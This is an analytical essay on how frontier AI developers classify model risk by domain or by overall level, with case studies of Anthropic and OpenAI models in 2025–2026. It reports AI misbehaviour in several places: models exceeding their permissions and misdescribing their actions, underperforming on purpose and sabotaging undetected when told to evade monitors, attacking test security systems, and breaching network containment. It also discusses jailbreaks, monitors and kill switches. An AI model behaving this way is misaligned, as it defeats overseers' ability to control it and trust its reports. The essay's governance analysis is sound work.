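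Ziosi and colleagues suggest that the harms a total would have to cover, including economic damage, physical harm, erosion of trust and violations of rights, may seem impossible to measure on a common scale. They also warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision. For example, an average of 1.33 looks more exact than the three judgements behind it, any of which might have been different.

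### Errors that add up

Suppose a new model is truly below the threshold in all four of the domains its developer tests, and that each domain's tests have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly putting it over. If these errors are independent, the chance that all four sets of tests are right is 0.95⁴, or 81.5 per cent. Under the highest-domain rule, the developer would therefore wrongly raise the overall level 18.5 per cent of the time. With ten domains, the figure would be 40 per cent.

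A domain profile would contain a false finding just as often as an overall level would be false, but a false cyber finding in a profile leads only to unnecessary cyber protections. A false overall level may lead to a whole package of protections, most of them for dangers that no test had indicated.

The 18.5 per cent figure applies if the errors are independent, but in practice they may not be. A developer may use the same techniques in every domain to draw out a model's abilities, so one flaw can affect all the results. If every error came from a shared flaw, the four false alarms would always occur together and the overall level would be wrong only 5 per cent of the time. If half of each test's errors came from a shared flaw and the rest were independent, it would be wrong about 12 per cent of the time. The maximum is 20 per cent, which would occur if no two false alarms coincided.

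Shared errors are more dangerous when they hide an ability. Suppose a model is over the threshold in all four domains, and each domain's tests have a 20 per cent chance of missing this. If the misses are independent, all four sets of tests miss only 0.16 per cent of the time (0.2⁴), and in every other case at least one domain raises the overall level. But if the misses have a common cause, such as sandbagging, the chance that all four miss can be as high as 20 per cent.

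A developer could keep the overall false alarm rate at 5 per cent by limiting the rate in each domain to about 1.3 per cent, if errors are independent. These stricter tests would require stronger evidence to put a model over a threshold, so they would also miss more real dangers unless the developer collected more data. Precautionary classification raises the false alarm rate, even though each precaution might be sensible for its own domain. If assessors have a 20 per cent chance of being unable to rule out each threshold for a model that is in fact below all four, the overall level would rise 59 per cent of the time, again assuming independence.

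### Small risks that add up

The opposite failure occurs when every domain passes and the total is still too high. Suppose a company accepts at most a 0.5 per cent annual chance of catastrophe in any domain, and its model carries a 0.4 per cent chance in each of four. Every domain is within the limit. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.996⁴ = 1.59 per cent,

more than three times the limit for a single domain. The highest-domain rule doesn't reveal this, since the highest figure is still 0.4 per cent. The average is 0.4 per cent too, and the count of crossed limits is zero.

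The calculation again assumes that the four catastrophes are independent, but here dependence matters less unless it is very strong. If no two of them could happen in the same year, the total would be 1.6 per cent. It would fall to 0.4 per cent only if all four always happened together. The expected harm is the same in every case. If each catastrophe kills 5,000 people, the model adds 4 × 0.004 × 5,000 = 80 expected deaths a year.

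A second assumption is that the four figures cover every route to catastrophe. The domain estimates might all omit the attack that Model D made possible, which combined persuasive messages with known hacking tools. The true total would then be above 1.6 per cent.

One remedy is to set a limit for the whole model first and then divide it between the domains. A total limit of 0.5 per cent would allow 0.125 per cent for each of four domains, or a larger share for a domain where the risk is harder to reduce. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) is less demanding. It asks companies to state the most risk they will accept in each domain, ideally as a probability and a severity, and allows the same limit in every domain. OpenAI scored 16 per cent for setting its risk tolerance, with partial credit for its definition of severe harm. Outsiders could add up published domain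 limits, but a company could meet all of them without having decided what total risk it would accept.

Adding risks also requires probabilities, which developers seldom have. Capability scores of 2 in biology and 2 in cyberattack don't add up to a risk of 4. Even where estimates exist, the least reliable one can dominate the total. Suppose three domains carry well-supported risks of 0.4 per cent each, and the risk of losing control of the model is somewhere between 0.01 and 4 per cent. The total then lies between 1.2 and 5.1 per cent, and nearly all of that range comes from the domain the developer knows least about. This is a realistic difficulty because, as Ziosi and colleagues note, there are no relevant historical data on loss of control.

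### Cox's criticism of risk matrices

Many organisations use a risk matrix to avoid estimating exact probabilities. The matrix is a table that gives a priority, such as low, medium or high, for each combination of two categories: how often a harm might occur and how severe it would be. Ziosi and colleagues report that the EU's Code of Practice accepts a matrix as one format for estimates of AI risk. Although a matrix combines two ranks within one domain and an overall level combines several domains, both can go wrong in similar ways.

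Users of risk matrices widely believe that the ranking in the matrix reflects an underlying numerical ranking, according to *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a post about project management on the blog Eight to Late. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) examined the mathematics and found that this belief is often wrong. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, possibly less than 10 per cent.

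A risk matrix can lead people to deal with a smaller risk before a larger one. In an invented four-cell matrix, a hazard counts as likely if its annual chance is above 50 per cent, and as severe if it would kill more than 500 people. A hazard that is both is rated high, one that is only likely or only severe is medium, and one that is neither is low. A hazard with a 70 per cent chance of killing 50 people is therefore medium, with 35 expected deaths a year. One with a 40 per cent chance of killing 400 people is low, with 160 expected deaths a year. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example from Cox in which a US military standard similarly ranks two fuel-leak hazards in the wrong order.

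Cox found that risk matrices can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random when frequent hazards are mild and rare ones are severe. AI risks may well fit that description, since small cybercrimes are frequent and an engineered epidemic would be rare but severe.

Very different risks can also end up in the same cell, which Cox calls range compression. In the invented matrix, a 55 per cent chance of 600 deaths and a 95 per cent chance of 100,000 deaths are both rated high. The highest-domain rule has the same weakness, because a model with findings of (3, 0, 0) gets the same overall level as one with (3, 3, 3).

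Assessors may give opposite ratings to the same risk. Suppose an attack has a 90 per cent chance of killing ten people and a 10 per cent chance of killing 10,000. An assessor who goes by the most likely outcome would call it mild, while one who goes by the expected number of deaths, 1,009, would call it severe. Both have followed the instructions, so they will keep disagreeing unless the framework specifies which figure to use.

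Cox also argues that categories can't show where to spend money effectively. Two domains may both be rated high even though $10 million of safeguards would prevent a hundred expected deaths in one and a single death in the other.

Cox concluded that people should use risk matrices with caution and explain the judgements built into them. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) proposes a way to fix the matrices used for public hazard warnings, deriving several warning levels from probabilistic forecasts of how severe a hazard or its impact will be. The method is meant to prevent perverse warnings and let forecasters check afterwards how well their warnings performed. AI developers would find it hard to copy because they have few probabilistic forecasts of catastrophe and almost no catastrophes to check them against.

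### Three ratings for federal computer systems

The US government has used both classification methods on its own computer systems. In February 2004 the Secretary of Commerce approved *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 199), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote. Agencies rate the potential impact of a breach as low, moderate or high for each of three security objectives: confidentiality (keeping information from people who shouldn't see it), integrity (preventing improper changes) and availability (having the system work when people need it). NIST (2004) explained in a bulletin that these ratings would help agencies identify their most important systems and be the starting point for choosing security controls.

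Two years later, NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 200, 2006) added a highest-domain rule, which NIST calls the high water mark. A system is low-impact only if all three ratings are low, and high-impact if any rating is high. Each overall level has its own baseline of security controls, which the agency tailors to the system. Three objectives with three possible ratings each again give 27 profiles, 19 of which are high-impact.

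NIST's reason, given in a footnote, is that the three objectives depend heavily on one another, and in most cases a breach of one ultimately affects the others. For example, an intruder who can alter a system's software can probably also read its data and shut it down. NIST also wanted the standard as a whole to make the choice of controls more consistent, comparable and repeatable across the government.

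FIPS 200 doesn't apply to national security systems, for which the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) issues separate instructions. CNSS's *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (CNSSI 1253, 2022) adopts the three ratings from FIPS 199 but expressly rejects the high water mark. Its tables link each control to the objectives it serves, so a system's three ratings together determine which controls it needs. CNSS says keeping the ratings separate makes the allocation of controls more specific and reduces the need for tailoring later.

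Suppose a flood-warning system publishes everything it knows but must never go down, so it is rated low for confidentiality, moderate for integrity and high for availability. Under NIST's FIPS 200, its owners start from the high baseline, including controls that mainly protect secrets, and must justify removing what they don't need. CNSS's method would require the strictest controls only where they serve availability. NIST's approach is simpler at the start, but CNSS's leaves less to adjust afterwards. Both organisations support their approaches with design arguments rather than measured results.

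NIST's reason applies when someone steals an AI model's weights, because the theft exposes every domain at once. It doesn't always apply when someone bypasses a filter, because a prompt that gets past a biology filter won't necessarily get past a cyber filter.

The ratings also measure different things. An agency estimates how much damage a breach would do to a system it already runs, and it knows what information is involved, while an AI developer tries to establish what a new model can do. The law that led to FIPS 199 also defines the three security objectives, so an agency does not have to consider whether one is missing, whereas AI developers choose their own domains and may have missed one.

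### The colour-coded terror alert

Another US attempt at an overall level, the Homeland Security Advisory System, reached far more people. From 2002 it rated the threat of terrorism on a five-colour scale, from green for low to red for severe. The rating was mostly national, but in August 2009 the Department of Homeland Security (2009) listed the country at yellow and all domestic and international flights at orange.

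The government had never lowered the scale to green or blue, two of its five levels, FEDweek reported. By April 2011, the two ratings had stayed at orange and yellow for nearly five years, according to The Washington Times (2011).

A task force reviewed the system in 2009 and reported to the Homeland Security Advisory Council. The Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009) records the view that the system had worked reasonably well for emergency services, which used the levels to calibrate their response, but had communicated poorly with the public. One might have expected the reverse from a scheme that reduced everything to a colour. According to the task force's summary, which Security Debrief published, police forces, fire departments and companies had prepared detailed plans for each level and could use the colour to choose between them, but members of the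 public had no such plans.

The task force thought a central flaw was that the level "more easily moves up than comes down". It recommended that any raised alert return to a standard state of guarded vigilance within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping it. It also wanted three levels instead of five, and alerts for the specific region or industry under threat. Members split evenly on whether to keep colours or other grades.

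Under a highest-domain rule, the overall level can stay high simply because it covers many domains, even if institutions are willing to lower it. If each of ten industries were under a real threat 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a national level set by the worst-affected industry would be raised 65 per cent of the time. An airport worker and a farmer would hear the same warning, though for most of that time neither would be in a threatened industry.

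Janet Napolitano, the Secretary of Homeland Security, announced the replacement in April 2011. She gave two reasons in The Christian Science Monitor's *Coming soon on Facebook and Twitter*: people could not tell from the colours what the threat was or what to do about it, and the system "had no natural way to be reduced" once a threat had passed. CBS News quoted her as conceding that the alerts had too often come with little practical information.

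The Department of Homeland Security's *The New National Terrorism Advisory System* (2011) describes what each alert would contain: whether the threat was elevated or imminent, a summary of the threat, what the authorities were doing, what the public could do, and an end date. The department kept a scale but cut it from five levels to two, and applied the level to a particular threat instead of to the country.

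The old system had other problems besides its single level. Several agencies often made public statements about the same threat, and the Congressional Research Service's *Post-9/11 National Threat Notification Efforts* found that their inconsistent messages had weakened public belief in the warnings. The task force said officials had also changed the level in ad hoc ways. A system with clear criteria and one spokesperson might have worked better, even with the same five colours.

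A terrorist threat can disappear when the police arrest the plotters, but a released model keeps its abilities, so an end date would make little sense for a classification based on a demonstrated capability. It would suit a precautionary classification better. If that classification lapsed after a year unless the developer renewed it with new evidence, the developer would have a reason to pay for the trial that could settle the question. To be safe, the protections would have to stay in place until the new evidence had been reviewed.

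## Matching safeguards to the classification

Once a developer has classified a model, it has to decide what to protect and how strongly. Some protections can follow the domain profile, so a worrying result in biology leads only to controls on biology. Others cover either the whole model or none of it. For those, the developer needs something close to an overall level, even if it never publishes one.

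### Divisible and indivisible safeguards

A safeguard is divisible if the developer can apply it in one risk domain without affecting the rest of the model. A filter, the clearest example, can block instructions for growing a pathogen and still let through a question about network security. Restricted access is also divisible, because a developer can let a few vetted security firms use a model to write attack code while everyone else uses the same model without that function.

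A model's weights can't be secured separately for each risk domain, because anyone who steals them gets all of the model's abilities. Their security therefore has to meet the requirements of the domain that demands the most protection. Under Google DeepMind's framework, for example, a model over the thresholds for both CBRN weapons and automated machine-learning research would need the security level for machine-learning research, which is the higher of the two.

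Publishing a model's weights has much the same effect as having them stolen. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) quotes a footnote in the company's policy warning that outsiders could probably remove a model's safeguards easily by fine-tuning it. A model with public weights might therefore never pass the tests that the ASL-3 Deployment Standard requires.

Protections against misaligned actions are also hard to confine to one domain. An agent working on an accounting task might break into a server to finish it, and a monitor that covered only cybersecurity work would miss this.

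| Type of safeguard | Can it cover one domain only? | What triggers it in OpenAI's version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Protections against misuse, such as filters | Yes | High capability in biology and chemistry, or in cybersecurity |
| Security for the weights | No | High capability in any tracked domain |
| Protections against misaligned actions, such as monitoring | Not reliably | High capability in cybersecurity |

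OpenAI says it treats cybersecurity differently because a model that could work for long periods without direction and get past sandboxes or monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track and reduce every other risk. A cyber finding therefore also bears on whether the safeguards in other domains will hold.

Anthropic makes a similar division with its separate deployment and security standards, under which Model C needed stronger security but no new filters.

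### Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3

In May 2025 Anthropic released two models together, Claude Sonnet 4 under the ASL-2 Standard and Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. The standards differed because of one domain. Opus 4 did better than Sonnet 4 on tasks about acquiring viruses, behaved more worryingly in sessions with expert testers and used tools better. Some outside testers told Anthropic that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested.

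Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 as a precaution, without having established that the model crossed CBRN-3. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had decided to protect its next frontier model this way whether or not the tests required it. The company wanted the protections ready before it needed them and expected to improve them with practice.

The main change for users was a set of classifiers, language models that read requests and answers in real time and block dangerous ones. To train them, Anthropic sorted possible uses into three groups (prohibited, clearly acceptable, and acceptable but relevant to its threat models), then generated artificial examples of each. At launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the CBRN-3 threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear ones.

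Anthropic designed these protections to block help with making a weapon that is given through many exchanges over a long period. It did not intend them to block single, widely available facts, such as the chemical formula for the nerve agent sarin. It expected the classifiers to block some legitimate requests by mistake, and let vetted organisations apply for exemptions from particular classifiers.

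When Anthropic announced the ASL-3 deployment measures, it said they were meant to address only CBRN weapons. ASL-3 therefore added no new filter for programming or hacking. Anthropic (2025) also determined that Opus 4 did not cross its threshold for AI research, so that domain was not a separate reason for stronger protection.

The security half of ASL-3 covered the entire model. Anthropic introduced more than 100 new controls. For example, an employee who needed access to the weights had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expired automatically.

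Anthropic also began limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights, which makes large models harder to steal because they take longer to copy. A thief could copy two terabytes of weights in under six hours at 100 megabytes a second, but would need 23 days at one megabyte a second and might well trigger an alarm in that time. Anthropic called its limits preliminary. The standard as a whole was meant to stop criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, but not a state that targeted Anthropic specifically.

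The ASL-3 label described two protections of very different breadth. Someone who read only the label might wrongly assume that Opus 4 had stricter cyber filters. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy gave each model one overall level, so the same biology results could have made Opus 4 an ASL-3 model in every respect, and Anthropic would have had less reason to keep its new filters so narrow.

Anthropic said it might withdraw or adjust Opus 4's protections if it later found that the model was below the threshold. Removing the classifiers would help biologists immediately, while relaxing the security would do little for any user.

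### Evidence that GPT-6 Astra was Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when told only the goal.

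OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, replaced "cannot rule out" with a finding that Astra met the threshold. The evidence included a score of 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model has to turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers during training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while producing far less text, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

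OpenAI also had experts assess Astra on a well-defended browser and operating system. Astra built an attack that escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

This is strong evidence that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws. It is less clear that it could do so in "many" critical systems, as the first condition requires, because OpenAI's published examples come from browser software and one operating system. Astra also scored only 42.4 per cent on ExploitGym, another test of attack skills, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI had to judge how far the examples generalised, and it was safer to risk wrongly rating Astra Critical than to risk rating it too low.

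### Controls on Astra's development and release

In August, before the September finding, OpenAI isolated Astra's test environments, restricted its access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection and encryption of its weights, and paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements. It also monitored every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. These controls applied whatever the subject of a task, because Astra itself might misuse its hacking skills while working on something else.

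Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the strictest controls applied to Astra and other cyber-related work. When a monitor flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expected its teams to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards for that level. OpenAI paused certain training for two weeks, continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls, and restarted its largest run on 28 August, four days before it announced the Critical finding. Its post of 1 September describes safeguards against two dangers, criminals using the model and the model acting without authorisation. The post sets out aims and measures, but no standard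 that outsiders could have used to check the decision, so readers have to trust OpenAI's judgement that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more reliably as a safeguard against criminals. In the company's tests with cyber jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement but not enough by itself, because an attacker who made ten such requests, each with an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, would have a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore added classifiers outside the model and made Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considered risky.

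According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Astra went first to organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak programme, with paying ChatGPT users and software developers to follow within days. Android Central reported that at launch people could use it for defensive tasks, such as checking code for security problems, but not for creating attacks. OpenAI initially limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and planned to extend it to more defenders through a tier called Daybreak Blue. Its published test results show what Astra could do with Daybreak Blue access, so the Critical label describes an ability that most users can't reach.

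The protections against unauthorised actions are much broader. OpenAI monitors Astra whenever it uses tools, whatever the task, and can stop suspicious activity automatically. OpenAI also tested Astra on extremely hard hacking exercises where it could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Astra never tried to, while GPT-5.6 Sol did in 56 per cent of these tests.

Other evidence is less reassuring. The UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI later added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The card also reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. When testers told Astra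 to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected. Because the monitoring covers every domain, a weakness in it affects them all.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the limits of capability levels

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model sometimes exceeded its permissions and described its actions inaccurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and communication with the user (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

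Neither a domain-by-domain classification nor an overall level would likely have stopped this release. GPT-6 Astra was already Critical in cybersecurity, and its successor presumably was too. Both would also have been Critical overall under the highest-domain rule. The two models would therefore have looked the same under either method, yet OpenAI released one and held back the other.

The cyber finding could still have mattered indirectly. A Critical model needs adequate safeguards against its own unauthorised actions, and these are harder to demonstrate for a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did. Version 2 also lists undermining safeguards, which includes deception, as a research category, and one possible response is to require that the safeguards of any High or Critical model withstand such behaviour. In the press accounts of its decision, OpenAI cited neither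 rule, only its standards for safety and alignment.

Part of the problem might even have looked like progress on capability tests. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had become less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Jain described how difficult it is to train an agent to push through obstacles without exceeding its permission. An agent that ignores a restriction may finish more tasks, and so score higher, than one that stops to ask.

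A developer could add a domain for loss of control, as OpenAI did in its Frontier Governance Framework. But Tier 2 in that domain requires expert-level skill and reliable evasion, and GPT-6.1 Astra could fall well short of that standard and still be unfit for release.

A behaviour level would also be less stable than a capability level. OpenAI planned to keep the same base model for later versions and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. If that worked, the next version could be just as good at hacking but much better at following instructions, so the developer would have to repeat the behaviour tests after each substantial round of training.

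Passing those tests would be weaker evidence of safety than failing them would be of danger. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that tests of behaviour can't provide strong evidence that a model isn't scheming, because a scheming model might take catastrophic actions so rarely that none occurs during testing. OpenAI therefore had firmer grounds for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra than it would have had for declaring it safe.

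### Protection by stage of development

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) organises protections by the stage a model has reached instead of by risk domain. In the research stage, OpenAI trains and tests the model in sealed environments. During internal deployment, employees use it for practical work, and during external deployment, people outside the company can use it. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

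OpenAI relies on different protections at each stage because its knowledge of the model and the model's access both change. A model in training may be badly aligned, so the company depends mainly on containment and monitoring. It now believes frontier training should happen without live internet access, and it tests the containment by having teams of its strongest models try to break out.

During internal deployment at OpenAI, a model can reach the wider internet and the company's messages, code and infrastructure, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. At this stage, OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on controls in the surrounding system, and watches for leaked data and attempts to bypass restrictions.

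A rule that covers every training run protects against a model whose abilities nobody has measured yet. A developer can't classify a model's abilities until the model has them, and by the time the developer does so, the model may have been using them in training for weeks. OpenAI revised its rules after the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which unreleased agents escaped a test.

OpenAI also built a system called Control Room to stop research jobs quickly. OpenAI's *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) puts the maximum delay between an instruction to stop and the end of the model's output at 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests to the models it controls. Whatever the risk domain, every research job that uses a model as an agent must have an approved safety case, which is a written argument, with evidence, that the activity is safe enough.

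How much protection this gives depends on the quality of the safety cases. OpenAI called the training guidelines it published in September an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines covered only reinforcement learning.

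A faster switch also doesn't make people decide faster. On 20 September a model in training found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took roughly another two and a half hours to stop the run. If staff had met the 30-minute limit from August and then used Control Room, the run would have ended within about 46 minutes of the breach. IT之家 reports that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days afterwards.

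The stages do not replace domain findings. OpenAI still asks at each stage whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access, which requires knowing what those capabilities are. Stages determine when a protection applies, but developers still need domains to decide which subjects a divisible protection, such as a filter for released models, should target.

### Over-protection and under-protection

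Over-protection can interrupt work. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might slow or stop legitimate activity, including long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users might have to review an action before continuing, and tasks run through OpenAI's API would stop. Over-protection can also delay safety research. In August, a significant number of Astra workloads stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to secure environments, although Help Net Security reports that the company moved safety and alignment work first.

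Applying a filter only to the relevant domain reduces the number of harmless tasks it blocks. Suppose a model handles ten million tasks a day, of which 100 are attempts to make a biological weapon. A filter catches 95 per cent of the attempts and wrongly blocks one harmless task in a thousand. Applied to every task, it blocks 95 attempts and about 10,000 harmless tasks. If the developer can confine it to the 2 per cent of tasks that concern biology, it still blocks 95 attempts but only about 200 harmless tasks. Classifying models by overall level would lose this advantage if reaching a level switched on every filter at once.

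Under-protection is harder to notice than over-protection. Users complain about blocked requests within hours, but a missing safeguard may attract no attention until something goes wrong, as happened with the unmonitored model that broke into Hugging Face. A developer that adjusts its safeguards mainly in response to complaints will therefore tend to loosen them.

Separate thresholds for each domain can leave security too weak even when a model is classified correctly in every domain. Suppose Model H falls just short of the threshold in three domains, and in each one the expected harm from theft is 90 per cent of the amount that would justify stronger security. Its security would not be upgraded, even though a thief would get all three abilities and the combined expected harm would be 2.7 times that amount.

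Matching safeguards to domains can also leave a gap. If Model C, which is dangerous only in AI research, reached High in OpenAI's category for AI self-improvement, it would need stronger security but would not clearly need protections against misalignment, even though it would be working on the company's own models. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* tentatively favors having internal use of such a model trigger those protections. OpenAI has closed part of this gap in practice by monitoring all internal deployments that use tools, as it described in November. This monitoring does not depend on a finding in any domain.

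## Comparing classifications across developers and over time

A developer can choose safeguards using only its own findings, but anyone comparing how dangerous two companies' models are has to match findings that different people made against different thresholds. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, show how far this is possible.

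### GPT-6 Astra beside Claude Opus 5.5

The table lists both companies' findings, the substance of each threshold and the testers the companies name. The fourth column describes thresholds from version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, which show only what a third company's results would have to match. It contains no findings about a Google model.

| Domain | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Google DeepMind's nearest threshold | Do the two findings match? |
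|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological and chemical weapons | High, as a precaution: meaningful help for novices, compared with the tools of 2021. Testers: OpenAI, SecureBio | Treated as CB-1: significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds. Tester: Anthropic | Uplift for actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm at severe scale; also covers nuclear and radiological threats | Roughly |
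| Novel biological and chemical weapons | Below Critical: enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or making a threat with no human help. Testers: OpenAI, SecureBio | Below CB-2: standing in for world-leading specialists. Tester: Anthropic | No separate level | In one direction only |
| Cyberattack | Critical: exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or carrying out a new kind of attack from a goal alone. Testers: OpenAI, Irregular | No level | One level | No, because Anthropic set no threshold |
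| AI research automation | Below High: like giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer. Tester: OpenAI | Below the threshold: replacing all research staff, or doubling the pace of progress. Testers: Anthropic and outside evaluators | Two levels, for accelerating research and for automating it | No, because the thresholds differ |
| Misalignment | No level. Testers: OpenAI, UK AI Security Institute | Risk of catastrophe "low". Tester: Anthropic | Exploratory approach | No, because Anthropic rated risk after safeguards |
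| Manipulation | No level | No level | One level | Nothing to match |

According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), outside evaluators including METR and Frontier Design tested the model before release. In its summary of the system card, Anthropic says outside testing agreed with its finding on AI research, but it names no outside tester for biology or cyberattack.

The companies' classifications are most similar for known biological and chemical weapons. Each treats its model as over its threshold, and both thresholds concern people with some technical training. However, OpenAI has little evidence for the chemical part of its finding. It considers biological threats potentially more severe, so it concentrates its tests on biology and applies the results to the whole category.

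The biological finding also depends on how testers score refusals. OpenAI ran four tests for the High threshold and gave each an indicative level based on how well human experts do. Astra exceeded three of the four levels. One of those three tests has 60 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory knowledge, with an indicative level of 80 per cent. Astra scored 63 per cent, or 90 per cent if every refusal counts as a correct answer. These scores correspond to 38 right answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers. OpenAI uses the higher figure to avoid underestimating the model. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, excludes refused questions from its own scores, which would give Astra 38/44, or 86 per cent. Astra therefore exceeds the indicative level only if refusals are counted as correct or excluded. Another company's percentage on the same test would be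 comparable only if it scored refusals the same way.

### Findings that translate in one direction

Both models are below their developer's threshold for novel weapons, but the thresholds are set at different levels. A model over CB-2 could stand in for a world-leading specialist throughout the development of a new weapon, so it could surely enable an expert to develop one and would almost certainly be Critical at OpenAI. A model that is Critical at OpenAI may not be over CB-2, because it might help an expert a great deal without being able to replace one. If Astra is below Critical, as OpenAI found, it should therefore also be below CB-2, but Opus 5.5 might or might not be Critical by OpenAI's definition.

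The developers also used different evidence. OpenAI tested whether Astra could predict the results of laboratory experiments, most of them unpublished, and Astra fell short of the indicative level on all four current tests. Anthropic compared Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1 and found that it differed only modestly and had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

The same asymmetry applies to AI research automation. A model that falls short of a good mid-career assistant can't replace a whole research staff, so Astra would presumably fall below that part of Anthropic's threshold too. (Nobody can tell whether it would double Anthropic's pace of progress without putting it to work there.) Opus 5.5 could be far below Anthropic's threshold and still above OpenAI's. Anthropic describes it as "far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers", but it could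 still be an excellent assistant. OpenAI tests for that kind of ability with 41 real bugs from its own research, which had taken its researchers hours or days to fix. Astra solved 78 per cent, which OpenAI says is below its indicative level for High. The two models would be easier to compare if Opus 5.5 took the same test, but the bugs come from OpenAI's private experiments.

### The empty cell for cyberattack

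Anthropic does not assign Opus 5.5 a cyber level. It reports that the model equals or exceeds Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the system card, and says it sees "no indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities". The quoted statement is relevant to OpenAI's condition for Critical about new kinds of attack, but not to its condition about unknown flaws.

Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, and OpenAI tested Astra on both, but results from the same test may not be comparable. On ExploitBench, OpenAI gives each model five attempts at every flaw and awards full credit if any attempt takes complete control. A model with an even chance of success on each attempt would get full credit for about 97 per cent of the flaws (1 − 0.5⁵), whereas a tester who allowed one attempt would report about 50 per cent. OpenAI also changed its scoring slightly between GPT-5.6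 Sol and Astra, which raised scores a little, and it ran a version of ExploitGym that keeps the model offline. Comparing Astra with Opus 5.5 would require the same settings for both.

A model's classification can also depend on who tests it. Irregular, a security company, tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's own experts saw Astra defeat hardened targets, which is much of the basis for the Critical finding. The results may differ because of the effort involved. In OpenAI's test, Astra could use up to 64 helper agents, and it took 29 hours to break a browser build that lacked some protections and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release. A developer that relied only on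 Irregular's results would have had a weaker case for calling the same model Critical.

### What an overall level would have added

Under the highest-domain rule, with OpenAI's domains, Astra's overall level would be Critical because of cyberattack. Opus 5.5 would be at least High if CB-1 counts as equivalent to High, but its exact level depends on the empty cyberattack cell. The two models would tie if OpenAI's testers would have found Opus 5.5 Critical in cyberattack, and otherwise Astra would rank higher.

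Under Anthropic's thresholds, however, the two models would probably tie, because both would be over CB-1 and probably over no other threshold. Astra's hacking ability wouldn't count, since Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattack. A Google model might complicate the comparison further by reaching the highest level in manipulation, for which neither of the other companies has a threshold.

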